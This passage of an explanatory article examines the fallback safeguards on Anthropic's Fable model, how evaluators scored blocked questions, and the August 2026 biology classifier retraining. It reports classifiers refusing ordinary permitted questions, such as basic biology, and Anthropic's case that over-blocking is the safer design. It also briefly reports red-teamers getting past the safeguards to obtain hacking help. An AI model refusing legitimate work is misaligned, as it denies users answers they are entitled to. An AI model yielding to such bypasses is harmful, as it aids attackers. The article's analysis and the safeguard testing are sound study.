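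The loss for a particular user can also be much larger than the average. If Opus is 10 points less accurate than Fable and answers 4% of all requests, average accuracy falls by 0.4 points, but it falls by 10 points for a toxicologist whose questions all go to Opus.

### How evaluators scored a blocked question

Evaluators had to decide whether to count Opus's answers as Fable's. Artificial Analysis did, and published the blended score. Vals AI, another testing company, published two sets of scores, one that included Opus's answers and one that counted every block as a failure. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that counting blocks as failures barely changed Fable's overall score, which fell from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, Fable's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th.

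If both GPQA scores come from the same run, the 37.6-point gap between them is the share of questions that Fable's classifiers blocked and Opus then answered correctly. In that case, the classifiers must have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions.

The score that counts blocks as failures shows what a developer gets from the API without setting up a fallback, while the blended score is closer to what people see in the app. Only the Mythos scores measure how capable the underlying model is, and outsiders couldn't check them because Anthropic hadn't released Mythos to the public.

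Some evaluators tried to measure Fable alone by excluding the tasks that triggered its safeguards. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, reported a pass rate of 22.8% on the tasks that Fable handled alone, 17.6% on those where Opus took over and 22.0% overall. The two groups contain different tasks, and the blocked ones may be harder, so the 5.2-point gap doesn't show how much the switch lowered the pass rate. The figures are also hard to reconcile, because the evaluators said that Fable refused about 35% of tasks, but an overall rate of 22.0% implies that Opus took over in only about 15%.

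Finding out which model answered takes some care. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, records a switch between models in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Testing software from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lets an evaluator name the fallback models for each test.

In its table for Fable 5.1, which came out in September 2026, Anthropic mixed the two methods. On one test of computer use, a block counted as zero for both Fable 5.1 and the older Fable 5. On AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, a block counted as zero only for Fable 5, while other models finished the blocked tasks for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% on that test and Fable 5 scored 17.1%. Part of that gap may come from this difference in scoring, but Anthropic doesn't give the number of blocked tasks, which would be needed to work out how much.

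### Complaints from users and Anthropic's defence

Users noticed the false rejections immediately. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reported that in tests by *The Verge* and *Business Insider*, the question "What are mitochondria" went to Opus 4.8, as did questions about mRNA vaccines and the basic mechanisms of cancer. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, reported that the classifier fired on practically the first turn of new Claude Code sessions. The classifiers also read files and memory, so the researcher's earlier work may have triggered them, but the report doesn't establish this.

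Anthropic admits that it launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked and expected this to frustrate legitimate users. It defends the decision by arguing that helpful and harmful biology often look the same. Live vaccine makers have to grow the germ the vaccine protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Someone planning a weapon can describe the work as ordinary research. Anthropic judged that one serious misuse could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

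Falling back to Opus strengthens this argument. When the dummy is a refusal, a false rejection leaves the user with no answer. With the fallback, the user still gets Opus's answer, so Anthropic can tolerate a judge that makes many more false rejections. For a question about mitochondria, that answer is probably almost as good as Fable's. The argument is weaker for professional biologists, who wanted Fable for the work at which Opus is worse.

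Anthropic's billing rules give some idea of where false rejections remain common. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for requests blocked before any output if they concern biology, frontier model development or the extraction of reasoning, because false rejections are least common in those subjects. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage, and it warns people doing routine security work to expect frequent fallbacks.

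### The August 2026 change to the biology classifier

In August Anthropic rewrote the biology rules with advice from internal and outside experts, described harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that these changes cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across Anthropic's products in the company's own testing. Fable now answers most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, now Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

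The 85% drop is in the rejection rate for biology alone, so its effect on total fallbacks depends on how many of them were about biology. If half were, the total would drop by about 42%. The loss of accuracy on biology questions may shrink by less than 85%, because the remaining blocks are on advanced research questions, where Fable's lead over Opus is probably largest.

Anthropic also checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful material and on research with possible harmful uses, but it gave no rate of false approvals before or after the change. Suppose the old classifier blocked 1,000 requests, 20 of them dangerous, and the new one blocks 150 of the same requests. The cut is 85% whether those 150 include all 20 dangerous requests or only ten. Anthropic attributes the improvement to a classifier that distinguishes better between harmless and risky questions,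 which is plausible given the retraining. But a company could produce the same 85% cut by raising the threshold, so readers can't tell from the published figure which explanation is right.

Anthropic published more evidence about false approvals for the cybersecurity classifiers. In a public contest with about 100,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, attackers found two ways past them, each of which worked on only one task. The UK AI Security Institute did better against Fable's own safeguards. It got answers to single hacking questions within hours, and after about two more days it sometimes got through several steps of a longer attack.

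Even a better classifier can't always tell a vaccine researcher from a weapon maker, because the two may send exactly the same request. Anthropic now also considers who is asking. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations access to its most capable models with looser biology safeguards, so these models can answer a question from a verified laboratory that a weaker model would answer for anyone else.
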